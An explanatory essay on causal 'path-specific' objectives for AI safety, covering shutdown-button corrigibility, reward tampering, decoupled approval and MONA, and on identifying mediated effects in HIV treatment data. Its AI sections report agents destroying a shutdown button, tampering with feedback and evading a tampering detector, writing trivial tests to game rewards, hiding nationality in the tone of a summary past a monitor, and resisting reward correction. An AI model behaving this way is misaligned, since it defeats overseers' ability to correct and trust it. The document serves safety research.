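Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, gave a rule for an agent that should ignore whatever its action does through one variable. Call the action A, the channel B, the outcome C and the utility of the outcome U. The rule compares the agent's policy *d*, a probability distribution over actions, with each alternative policy *d′*:

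score of *d′* against *d* = average of U(C(A′, B(A))), with A drawn from *d* and A′ drawn separately from *d′*

When an alternative policy is evaluated, the channel behaves as if the agent had followed its own policy, while everything else responds to the alternative. The agent's policy is optimal if no alternative scores higher than it does while the channel responds to the agent's policy. In the causal diagram, this rule cuts the arrow from the agent's action to the channel. The channel responds instead to a default action, which is a second, separate draw from the agent's own policy.

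An optimal policy is therefore a fixed point, meaning that it determines how the channel behaves and is itself among the policies that score best given that behaviour. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but it may have to choose at random.

Taylor and Olah show this with a game about paperclips. If nobody presses the shutdown button, utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody presses it, utility is 10 if the agent shut down immediately, 5 if the agent pressed the button and then shut down, and 0 otherwise. Humans will press the button if the agent makes ten paperclips.

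| Action | Actual utility | Utility with the button held unpressed | Utility with the button held pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | 9 | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button. Under the rule, destroying it is never worthwhile, because the score holds the button's state fixed and the agent would give up a paperclip without gaining anything. No other single action is optimal either. If the agent always makes ten paperclips, humans press the button, and given a pressed button, the agent would have scored higher by shutting down. If it always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would have scored higher by making ten paperclips. If the agent presses the button itself, it scores lower than if it shuts down immediately.

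If the chance of a press is *p*, shutting down scores 10*p* and making ten paperclips scores 10(1 − *p*). They tie at 5 when *p* is one half, which happens if the agent chooses each of them half the time. But the agent's actual utility is always 0, because humans press the button if it makes paperclips, which then count for nothing, and don't press it if it shuts down, which leaves no paperclips to count.

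A reader of the post offered a simpler example of the same gap. The agent picks 0 or 1, and an opponent sees the choice and always copies it. The agent earns 1 if the numbers differ, so it always earns 0. Under the rule, the optimal policy is a 50-50 mix with a score of 0.5, because the rule treats the opponent's number as if it were drawn separately.

The rule becomes harder to apply over several steps. In a ten-step version of the paperclip game, the agent can make one paperclip per step, and humans press the button once it has made eight. After a press, utility is the number of steps the agent spends shut down. Taylor and Olah suggested a policy that makes seven or eight paperclips with equal probability and then stops, which scores 5. Against that policy, the agent would do better to make eight paperclips, look at the button, and then shut down if it has been pressed or make two more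 if it hasn't. This scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the suggested policy is not a fixed point. A corrected policy sets out to make ten paperclips with probability 5/9, stopping if it sees a press, and shuts down immediately with probability 4/9. It scores about 5.6 by the rule but earns about 1.1 in practice.

A further objection is that the rule can make the agent ignore useful evidence about the button. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone presses the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 1 if it is not, and any other combination is worth nothing. An agent that made paperclips on heads and staples on tails would earn 1.5 on average. The rule gives this policy only 0.75, because it draws the button's state from a new coin toss. Always making paperclips scores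 1, so the agent does that and ignores the coin it saw.

Using the coin would have done no harm, since the agent cannot influence it. In practice, a system that noticed people preparing to shut it down could bring its work to a safe stop, but under this rule it has no reason to. The path-specific objective avoids the problem because it keeps the noise the same under the agent's action and the default. If the coin has landed heads, it also lands heads in the default case, and the agent makes a paperclip.

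### A default fixed in advance

Armstrong (2016), in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, proposed a simpler calculation. An agent with evidence *e* normally works out how likely each state *b* of the channel is given both its evidence and its action *a*. Armstrong drops the action from that step:

score of *a* = sum over *b* and *c* of P(*b* given *e*) × P(*c* given *b*, *a* and *e*) × U(*c*)

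This also cuts the arrow from the action to the channel. The probability of *b* still depends on some assumption about what the agent will do, so the designers have to supply a second, default distribution over actions, which the agent does not optimise. No fixed point is needed. The agent can use the coin because the coin is part of its evidence.

The result then depends heavily on the default. If the designers of the one-step paperclip game choose "shut down at once", nobody presses the button under that default. The agent therefore makes ten paperclips, and humans shut it down, so it earns 0. If the designers choose "make ten paperclips" instead, the agent expects humans to press the button, so it shuts down at once and also earns 0.

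Taylor objected that such a default may have little to do with the agent's real behaviour. If people would not press the button while the agent acted at random, an agent with a random default is confident that nobody will press it, and makes no effort to check whether anybody has. One fix is to update the default at each step to account for everything the agent has done so far, but not the action it is now choosing. The agent would then check the button after doing something likely to provoke a press. But it might also have a reason, early on, to rewrite itself to keep its first estimate permanently.

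A comment written three years later describes a more basic fault. Suppose the agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed unless the ticket wins. An unpressed button is then proof of a win. If the button has an even chance of staying unpressed by default, the formula assigns at least an even chance to winning the jackpot, however unlikely a win really is. This happens because the formula conditions on the button's state, as if the agent had observed it. Taylor and Olah's rule instead intervenes on the button, which gives no evidence about the lottery. The path-specific objective avoids the fault in the same way.

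### Keeping the present reward function

The same methods can protect the reward function, which people may update as they notice mistakes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. Two squares hold the reward weights for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on a square switches its weight between −1 and +1. If the agent visits the user, the user sets both weights correctly. An ordinary agent sets both weights to +1 and collects everything.

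In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges all future states by the reward function it has now. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. The method cuts the arrows from later reward functions to later rewards and uses the present reward function as the fixed default. An agent currently rewarded for rocks therefore gains nothing by changing the reward function's weights so that diamonds count as well.

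This cut leaves another path open, because a later reward function also determines the agent's later actions. If the user corrects the weights, the agent will start collecting diamonds, which is a bad outcome according to its current reward function. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its reward function. In the grid, it avoids both the user and the weights and gathers rocks.

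Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish a second version, which plans as if it will control all its future actions and use them to serve its present reward function. This also cuts the path through the agent's later choices. The agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds. The better version depends on whether the designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it. Everitt and colleagues also cite work suggesting that, of two common learning algorithms, some variants of SARSA may take future changes of reward function into account, while Q-learning may ignore them.

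These results assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This fails if, for example, other agents can read the reward function, since the agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. In the terms of the path-specific objective, the assumption is that the delicate state does not directly influence the robust state. Farquhar and colleagues describe the earlier work this way in their text, although an entry in their summary table can be read as the opposite. The text is correct, since Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that there is no arrow for such an influence, and the causal graphs in the 2020 work on reward learning described next have none either. The path-specific objective does not need this assumption, because it lets the delicate state affect everything else at its default value.

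### What the reward function would have been

An agent that freezes its present reward function cannot plan for corrections it could foresee. The alternative is to let it learn the right reward function without letting it steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties meant to prevent such steering.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function R depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's experience can reveal but not alter. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities of R in each possible environment such that

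P(R given history) = sum over environments of P(R given environment) × P(environment given history)

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy does not change the reward function it learns on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced its reward by 1 under both goals, because it would still get 9 instead of 1.

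If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent, the process is unriggable because the average answer is the same whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable because, when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the answer.

An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for the other side's win and then deliberately loses.

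A counterfactual can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent's goal is whatever somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If the goal is instead what somebody would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the message doesn't change it. Designers can apply this idea by choosing a default policy and using the reward function that the agent would have learnt by following it, so that the agent's actual history doesn't affect its reward function.

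Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a small grid with money to the north of the agent, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother further away. Each step costs 0.1. The default policy walks to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. An agent that has asked nobody gives each career half the weight. They ran the learning algorithm 1,000 times in each setting, with these results for the best policies, scored by the mother's answer:

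| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

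In the second row, the ordinary learner could predict the answer but avoided hearing it, because a definite answer of "doctor" would have lowered its score. The comparison favours the counterfactual learner because the default policy defines both its goal and the correct answer. If the father were the wiser parent, a default of asking the mother would have given the counterfactual learner the wrong goal.

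Everitt and colleagues apply the same construction to rocks and diamonds. Under their safe default policy, the agent goes to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the weights, so it gathers diamonds whether or not it visits the user. Its only remaining incentive to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the one the default policy would have produced. Usually that only means learning more about the task, but the agent might also interrogate the user. It may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the default policy.

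Making a learning process uninfluenceable also conflicts with ordinary human control. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a great deal in advance.

### Feedback on a different action

Counterfactual reward functions require predicting what people would have done in another situation. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to avoid that prediction when an overseer scores individual actions. The scores, called approval, already account for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise the approval of its present action.

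An agent may still tamper with the approval signal as it arrives. Suppose working gets an approval of 1, while tampering gets 0 but adds 10 to the next score the agent sees. An ordinary approval-trained agent sees 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper.

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other, and training uses only that score. If the policy tampers one time in five, tampering raises the average score by 2 whichever action the agent asks about. Queries about working then average 3 and queries about tampering average 2. This difference of 1 is the same as it would be without tampering, so training moves the policy towards working.

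The method removes the causal link from the action being evaluated to the corruption of its own score. As in Taylor and Olah's rule, the default action is sampled separately from the agent's current policy. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise the score only for queries about themselves. For example, a system might persuade its overseer that persuasion is good.

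In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game. They believed theirs was the first experimental study of tampering incentives in agents controlled by neural networks. The agent collected apples, and the distance between two blocks displayed its feedback, so it could change the feedback it received by moving a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the displayed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

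| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

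Decoupling cut tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two thirds with policy gradients, the other learning algorithm tested. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval itself. Agents trained on approval tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for one. The approval was unusually good because it came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human overseer would have to judge actions that nobody had carried out.

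The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector worked well on agents that had not trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to turn between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", likewise trains an agent on approval, together with the immediate reward of each step. It cuts every path from the present action through later states to later rewards, rather than protecting one chosen variable. MONA relies on the overseer's forecast instead of the later states, so it needs no default action from which to calculate how those states would have developed. The designers do not have to identify which part of the environment is delicate, but the agent also loses later rewards it could have earned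 legitimately, unless the overseer foresees them.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods received the same feedback but differed in whether rewards from later steps could reinforce earlier steps.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test used an already sorted list, and the agent's code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten training runs with each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests.

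The second setting was a loan application. The model first summarised the application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. The model then used this summary to accept or reject the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

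In all five runs, the MONA agent scored close to 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored higher even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. When two applications differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances less doubtfully than those of the English applicant, who was labelled for rejection in the data. When the researchers switched the nationality labels, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

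It is less clear that the monitor taught the ordinary agent to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, yet the agent still hid it in the tone. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The designers wanted one box in the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. In another test, the researchers applied MONA training to an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent stopped doing so. This suggests that MONA works by changing what training rewards,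 not only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

These results depend on how the overseer forms its approval. In another loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the outcome as the approval score. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Basing approval on the summary's effects had restored a path that MONA had removed.

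MONA limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval reflects perfect foresight, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval reflects how well the expert would do from that point. But MONA would probably not have found AlphaGo's 37th move in its second Go game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to leading players at the time. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could still detect and correct.

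MONA also does not prevent an agent from gaining reward improperly within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Likewise, a chatbot can earn a high rating by flattering the user in one reply.

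## HIV treatment and adherence: when a path-specific effect can be computed from data

The robot's designers built its world, so they can rerun it with a different action and the same noise. Doctors cannot do this with a patient, so they need to know whether records of people who took one drug or another are enough to determine a drug's effect along a particular causal path. A quantity is identifiable if every causal model that fits the data and the researchers' assumptions gives it the same value. If two such models give it different values, more data of the same kind will not be enough to determine which is right.

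### Drugs that fail and patients who stop taking them

HIV drugs work only in patients who take them regularly, and some are harder to take than others. *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (Miles, Shpitser and colleagues, 2014) studies how much of the difference in effectiveness between drug combinations is due to adherence, or how reliably patients take their pills. If patients miss doses because of the number of pills or the rules about meals, a clinic may be able to change those without changing the drug.

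The records covered 48,345 adults who started treatment in Nigeria between 2004 and 2010 under PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS relief programme. Each began on one of five drug combinations. A patient counted as adherent over six months if the pharmacy had supplied enough pills for at least 95% of the days. Laboratory tests at six months checked for toxicity, meaning damage to the liver, kidneys or blood. The outcome was virologic failure, meaning that the virus was not suppressed by the end of the first year.

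| Main drugs | Toxicity at six months | Adherent in months 7 to 12 | Virologic failure | Adjusted risk of failure, relative to the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenofovir, efavirenz | 5.0% | 59% | 5.5% | 0.52 |
| Zidovudine, efavirenz | 4.9% | 53% | 8.0% | 0.72 |
| Zidovudine, nevirapine | 5.8% | 61% | 8.2% | 0.80 |
| Stavudine, nevirapine | 5.2% | 40% | 8.3% | 0.92 |
| Tenofovir, nevirapine | 7.7% | 62% | 10.7% | 1 |

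The last column adjusts for age, sex, stage of disease and other facts the clinics recorded before treatment. The combination that failed most often also had the best late adherence, so irregular pill-taking is unlikely to be the main reason it failed. It also had the most toxicity, which complicates the analysis because toxicity can lead patients to stop taking their pills and may also stop the body from processing the drug properly.

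### Why nobody can observe a nested counterfactual

To measure a drug's effect through adherence, researchers need to know whether treatment with drug A would fail if a patient took it as regularly as they would have taken drug B. In the notation used for the news feed, this is failure(A, adherence(B)). Each patient takes either A or B, so researchers can't observe how regularly a patient on A would have taken B. They could make patients on A take their pills at a fixed rate, but they would need that missing information to choose the right rate for each patient.

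Averaging over groups doesn't remove the difficulty. The invented feed's nested average of 0.28 came from multiplying the share of readers in each mood after the calm article by the outraged article's click rate in that mood, then adding the results: 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.60. This calculation is correct only under an assumption called cross-world independence. For any mood, whether a reader would click on the outraged article in that mood must be unrelated to the mood the calm article would have left them in. The assumption is called cross-world because it connects a world in which the reader saw one article with a world in which the same reader saw the other.

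Without the assumption, even perfect experiments leave the nested average anywhere from 0 to 0.40. It is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40 if all the readers whom the calm article agitates would click on the outraged article when agitated, and everyone who would click on it when unagitated is unagitated after the calm one. It is 0 if the readers are matched the opposite way. The calm article scores 0.34, so at the top of this range the outraged article would score higher under the path-specific objective.

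A structural causal model with independent noise terms implies cross-world independence. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* advises caution about this assumption because no randomised trial can check it. The assumption fails if something unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. In the chapter's example, a trial invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent another 552 a booklet. To find out how much of the workshops' effect on depression came from helping people find a job, researchers have to adjust for how depressed they were beforehand, since that probably affects both their chances of getting a job and their later mood.

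Adjustment works for causes that come before the treatment. But suppose the workshops made people more confident, and confidence both helped them find jobs and lifted their mood directly. The researchers would then block part of the effect they want to measure if they adjusted for confidence, and would confuse the effect of a job with the effect of confidence if they didn't.

### The recanting witness

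Toxicity plays the same role in the HIV study as confidence does in the job trial. An invented example shows why no trial can solve the problem. An old drug causes toxicity in 20% of patients and a new one in 40%. Patients with toxicity stop taking their pills. Toxicity also stops the body from processing the drug, so the drugs suppress the virus only in patients who take their pills and have no toxicity. The old drug therefore suppresses the virus in 80% of patients and the new one in 60%.

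How many patients would have a suppressed virus if they had the old drug's toxicity but took their pills as they would have on the new drug? They would have to be free of toxicity on the old drug, so that their bodies could process it, and free of toxicity on the new drug, so that they kept taking their pills. The answer depends on whether the two drugs harm the same people:

- If everyone who suffers on the old drug would also suffer on the new one, 60% of patients are free of toxicity on both.
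- If nobody would suffer on both, only 40% are.

Every trial of these drugs would give the same results in either case, including a trial that forced patients to take or skip their pills. Giving each patient the two drugs in turn would help only if the first course left the patient and the virus unchanged. Assuming independent noise doesn't help, because a patient's toxicity on the old drug and on the new one both come from the same noise term, and neither the graph nor the data determines how the two are related.

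*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) turned this into a test on the graph. A variable is a recanting witness if a path whose effect is of interest and another path run together from the treatment to that variable, then separate on their way to the outcome. For one treatment and one outcome, and with independent noise, experiments can determine the path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. In the example, toxicity is a recanting witness because the path of interest runs from drug to toxicity to adherence to suppression, while another runs from drug to toxicity and straight to suppression. The calculation therefore requires the new drug's toxicity on one path and the old drug's on the other, a problem that even perfect measurement of toxicity would not remove.

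### What the HIV data can determine

The whole effect through adherence is therefore out of reach, so Miles and colleagues estimated a narrower one. They divided the year in two and looked only at adherence in the second half. Toxicity and early adherence, written *c* below, stay at the values they would have had on the reference drug. The nested counterfactual is

failure(reference, *c*(reference), late adherence(comparison, *c*(reference)))

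Since *c* has the same value throughout, it is not a recanting witness for this effect. With *m* for late adherence, the average risk of failure among patients with the same baseline characteristics is the sum, over all values of *c* and *m*, of

P(failure given *m*, *c* and the reference drug) × P(*m* given *c* and the comparison drug) × P(*c* given the reference drug)

The rates of toxicity and treatment failure come from patients on the reference drug. How regularly people take their medication, given their level of toxicity and early adherence, comes from patients on the comparison drug. The path-specific effect is the risk of treatment failure calculated by combining these estimates, minus the average risk on the reference drug.

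The estimates suggest that late adherence explains little of the difference between the combinations. It accounts for about 10% of the advantage of tenofovir with efavirenz over zidovudine with efavirenz. It reduces the advantage of zidovudine with efavirenz over tenofovir with nevirapine, because patients take the first combination less regularly. Without the path through late adherence, that advantage would be about 10% larger.

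Eight of the ten comparisons were statistically significant, with no correction for the number of tests. Late adherence helped explain the better drug's advantage in four of the eight and reduced that advantage in the other four. Three of the four comparisons where it helped explain the advantage involve stavudine, which has toxicities that the clinics did not measure, so those estimates are doubtful.

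The calculation assumes that doctors' choices of drug and patients' late adherence depend only on things the clinics recorded. It also assumes cross-world independence, meaning that late adherence on one drug is independent of toxicity and failure on the other. An advantage over standard methods is that the calculation remains valid if unrecorded biology affects both toxicity and failure.

The data were also incomplete, with the virus measurements that define failure missing for 42% of patients and complete records for only 9,931. Miles and colleagues filled in the missing values statistically. Using only the complete records moves zidovudine with nevirapine from third to second in the drug ranking and zidovudine with efavirenz from second to fourth.

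The narrower effect can also mislead anyone who mistakes it for the full effect through adherence. If drugs differ mainly in how patients take them during the first six months, the narrower effect misses most of the difference, and it can have the opposite sign from the full effect. In the invented example it is exactly zero, because toxicity is the only reason patients stop taking their pills.

### Choosing a treatment by its effect along one path

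A doctor who can estimate such effects can also use them to choose treatments, and *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) explains why one might want to. A drug's overall effect depends on both its chemistry and patients' willingness to take it. A clinic that can raise adherence to a known level needs to know which drug works best chemically for each patient, even if its only data come from patients whose adherence varied.

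Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, developed ways to learn such treatment rules from data. With one decision, the rule *f* maps a patient's history to a drug and maximises

average of outcome(*f*(history), adherence(reference drug))

This has the same form as the path-specific objective for one step. The treatment rule corresponds to the agent's policy, adherence corresponds to the delicate state, and the reference drug corresponds to the default action.

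They applied the method to more than 50,000 patients from the same Nigerian programme. The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count, a measure of the immune system for which higher is better. In the main analysis, they held toxicity and adherence at reference levels and compared the resulting path policy with an overall policy that maximised the outcome through all routes. The path policy had the higher expected outcome under three of the four estimation methods, but the two policies' 95% intervals overlapped under all four.

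Q-learning with two treatment decisions in the first year produced the largest difference. It gave 7.34 for the path policy (a typical count of about 1,540 cells per cubic millimetre) and 6.89 for the overall policy (about 980), compared with 5.64 (about 280) under the treatments patients actually received. The normal range is 500 to 1,500, so if the path policy's estimate were right, the choice of first-year drugs would move typical patients from well below normal to above it. Errors in the statistical model therefore probably account for much of the estimated gain.

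The two policies' scores also measure different things, because the path policy's score is calculated with toxicity and adherence held at their reference levels, and the overall policy's score with both responding to the drug. A higher score for the path policy therefore does not mean that patients would do better on it, just as the path-specific robot's score is not its ordinary return. Patients would get the estimated benefit only if the clinic also held toxicity and adherence at those levels.

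The policies can still assign different drugs. In one analysis, Nabi and colleagues divided the five combinations into two groups and searched for the best CD4 count at which to switch between them. The best threshold was 550 for the path policy and 250 for the overall policy, so the two policies assign different groups of combinations to every patient whose count falls between those values.

### The same structure in an AI agent

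When a recommender's good suggestions bring users back more often, the number of visits, which is part of the robust state, becomes a recanting witness. Extra visits lead to more clicks directly, because there are more occasions to click, and also by changing users' tastes. The path-specific objective allows only the direct route, so it needs

clicks(visits(suggestion), tastes(visits(default)))

The number of visits enters the calculation twice with different values, as toxicity did. A platform can randomise its suggestions for millions of users and learn exactly how often people visit after each one, but not whether the users who visit often after a suggestion would have visited often without it. The score can depend on this. With a single step, cross-world independence is enough to compute the score from data, because the change in visits comes too late to affect tastes within that step.

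Nabi and colleagues' objective is identifiable, even though their patients went through two treatment decisions, because they reset only the arrows that run from a drug to adherence. If the first drug improves patients' health at six months, and this affects how regularly they take their pills, the resulting change in adherence still counts towards the score. Health at six months therefore has only one value in the calculation. *Identification of Personalized Effects Associated with Causal Pathways* (Shpitser and Sherman, 2018) gives a general algorithm for determining when data can identify the result of such a policy.

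Farquhar and colleagues also cut the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state. Designers must therefore choose between the medical version, which they can compute from data under its assumptions, and one that removes the whole incentive.

### Ways round the problem

**Simulation.** A simulator with known noise terms, like the robot's, gives a single answer, but that answer depends on details of the simulator that can't be checked against any data. For the two invented drugs, a programmer might give each simulated patient a random number from 1 to 10, so that patients with 1 or 2 have toxicity on the old drug and patients with 1 to 4 have it on the new drug. Another programmer might also use 1 and 2 for the old drug but use 7 to 10 for the new one. Both simulators match every trial, but the nested quantity is 60% in one and 40% in the other.

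Researchers can report bounds, the whole range that the data allow, which here is 40% to 60%. This gives up a single answer but avoids assumptions about who suffers on both drugs. A cautious designer could train an agent on the lowest value in the range. If the ranges for two actions overlap, though, the data do not determine which is better.

**Splitting the treatment.** Some treatments have parts that people can separate. Smokers take in both smoke and nicotine, but a nicotine patch delivers only nicotine. Nabi and colleagues use this example to explain edge interventions, which give a cause different values along different arrows leaving it.

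Miles and colleagues describe how such a trial could work for HIV drugs. Patients on tenofovir with nevirapine had to take three pills a day, while those on tenofovir with efavirenz took two, and later one, on an empty stomach. A drug company might repackage the nevirapine combination to have the same pill count and meal rules as the efavirenz one. Randomly assigning patients to the original or repackaged version would measure the effect of pill count and meal rules on failure through late adherence, provided these affected nothing else.

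*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) builds a complete theory on such separations, without any nested counterfactuals. The theory's claims can be tested in future trials, and they closely match those of the older theory except where there is a recanting witness. But to apply the theory, somebody has to find parts that really are separable. It would be easy to put an outraged headline on a calm article, but much harder to write an outraged article that attracts the same clicks without affecting anyone's mood.

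In 2023, the statistician Iván Díaz proposed changing the information that travels along an arrow instead of the variable at its start. When a witness would need two values, one of the paths receives a substitute value, called a recanting twin, drawn at random from other people with the same baseline characteristics. Because the twin is not linked to the patient's own value, researchers no longer need to know whether the two drugs harm the same people.

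For the invented drugs, switching from the old drug to the new one lowers the suppression rate by 20 percentage points in total. The table divides this total between the two paths. Natural effects are defined by each patient's own nested counterfactuals.

| Path | Natural effect if the drugs harm the same people | Natural effect if they harm different people | Twin effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity to adherence to suppression | −20 | −40 | −16 |
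| Toxicity straight to suppression | 0 | +20 | −12 |
| Left over | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Total | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The twin effect for the path through adherence lies outside the range that the data allow for the natural effect. For the direct path, the twin effect can have the opposite sign from the natural effect. The +20 can arise even though toxicity is harmful. If the drugs harm different people, changing to the new drug's toxicity moves the damage onto patients who have already stopped taking their pills, so it does less harm.

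Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, tested how often such disagreements occur. They simulated models with known natural effects, using 320 parameter combinations in each scenario. In the four scenarios where the later mediator was continuous, the natural and twin effects ranked the paths differently in 38% to 60% of cases. For the path through both mediators, the two effects differed in sign in 18% to 37% of cases. These rates depend on the parameters, which they did not base on any real clinical setting, and some of the sign differences involved very small effects.

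Disagreements in ranking were more common when a person's two values of the witness were negatively correlated, as they are when two drugs harm different people. Researchers cannot learn this correlation from data. The natural and twin effects are equal in a linear outcome model in which the two mediators do not interact, and for yes-or-no outcomes the data limit how far apart they can be.

Twin effects can still be used to test whether a path is active. If a path makes no difference to anybody, its twin effect is zero, so a non-zero effect is evidence that the path is active in someone. Using twin effects as a training score is riskier, because an effect with the wrong sign could reward an agent for the influence that the designers wanted to exclude.

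**Proxies for a hidden witness.** The narrower effect in the HIV study requires a measured witness. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, show how to estimate such an effect when the witness is unmeasured, using two sets of proxies (variables that reflect the witness). In simulations with 1,000 people, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92% to 93% of the time, compared with 21% to 34% when the proxies were treated as the witness itself.

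They applied the method to American high school pupils in a college-preparatory or a general track, to estimate how much the choice of track affects adult wages through test scores. The hidden witness was a set of traits, such as self-discipline, that the track may shape and that may affect both scores and wages. One set of proxies was lateness, absence and time spent on homework, and the other was suspensions, fights and arrests.

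The path through test scores added $3.18 an hour to wages when these traits were set to the values they would have under the college track, but subtracted $3.47 when they were set to the values they would have under the general track. Wu and colleagues suggest that higher test scores may not raise wages without matching self-discipline.

That explanation depends on the proxies. The method assumes that homework time has no further connection with test scores after accounting for the hidden traits, the track and the pupils' backgrounds, which is hard to believe. It also still assumes cross-world independence, and it recovers only the path that avoids the witness. When a recommender acts repeatedly, the objective includes the direct path from visits to clicks. That path runs through the witness, so better proxies for visits would not make the objective identifiable.

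## Matching players in a game: protected and unprotected states that change together

If a recommender acts on each user only once, there may be no recanting witness, and then nothing in the graph suggests that the path-specific effect cannot be identified. In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman described how the method could still fail in an early design for a recommender, which scores posts by the clicks they would get from a user whose opinions had not changed.

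### Clicks predicted from the original opinions

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues proposed this design for a social media feed. Their diagram has the same structure as the one for the invented feed, with the user's opinions in place of mood. Designers can do little to stop posts from affecting what people think, but they can choose a score that does not depend on the influenced opinions.

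Everitt and colleagues therefore replace actual clicks with the clicks that a separate model predicts from the posts and the user's original opinions. An arrow still runs from the posts to the influenced opinions, but none runs from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive. The system still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, so, as they point out, it still delivers posts that the user wants.

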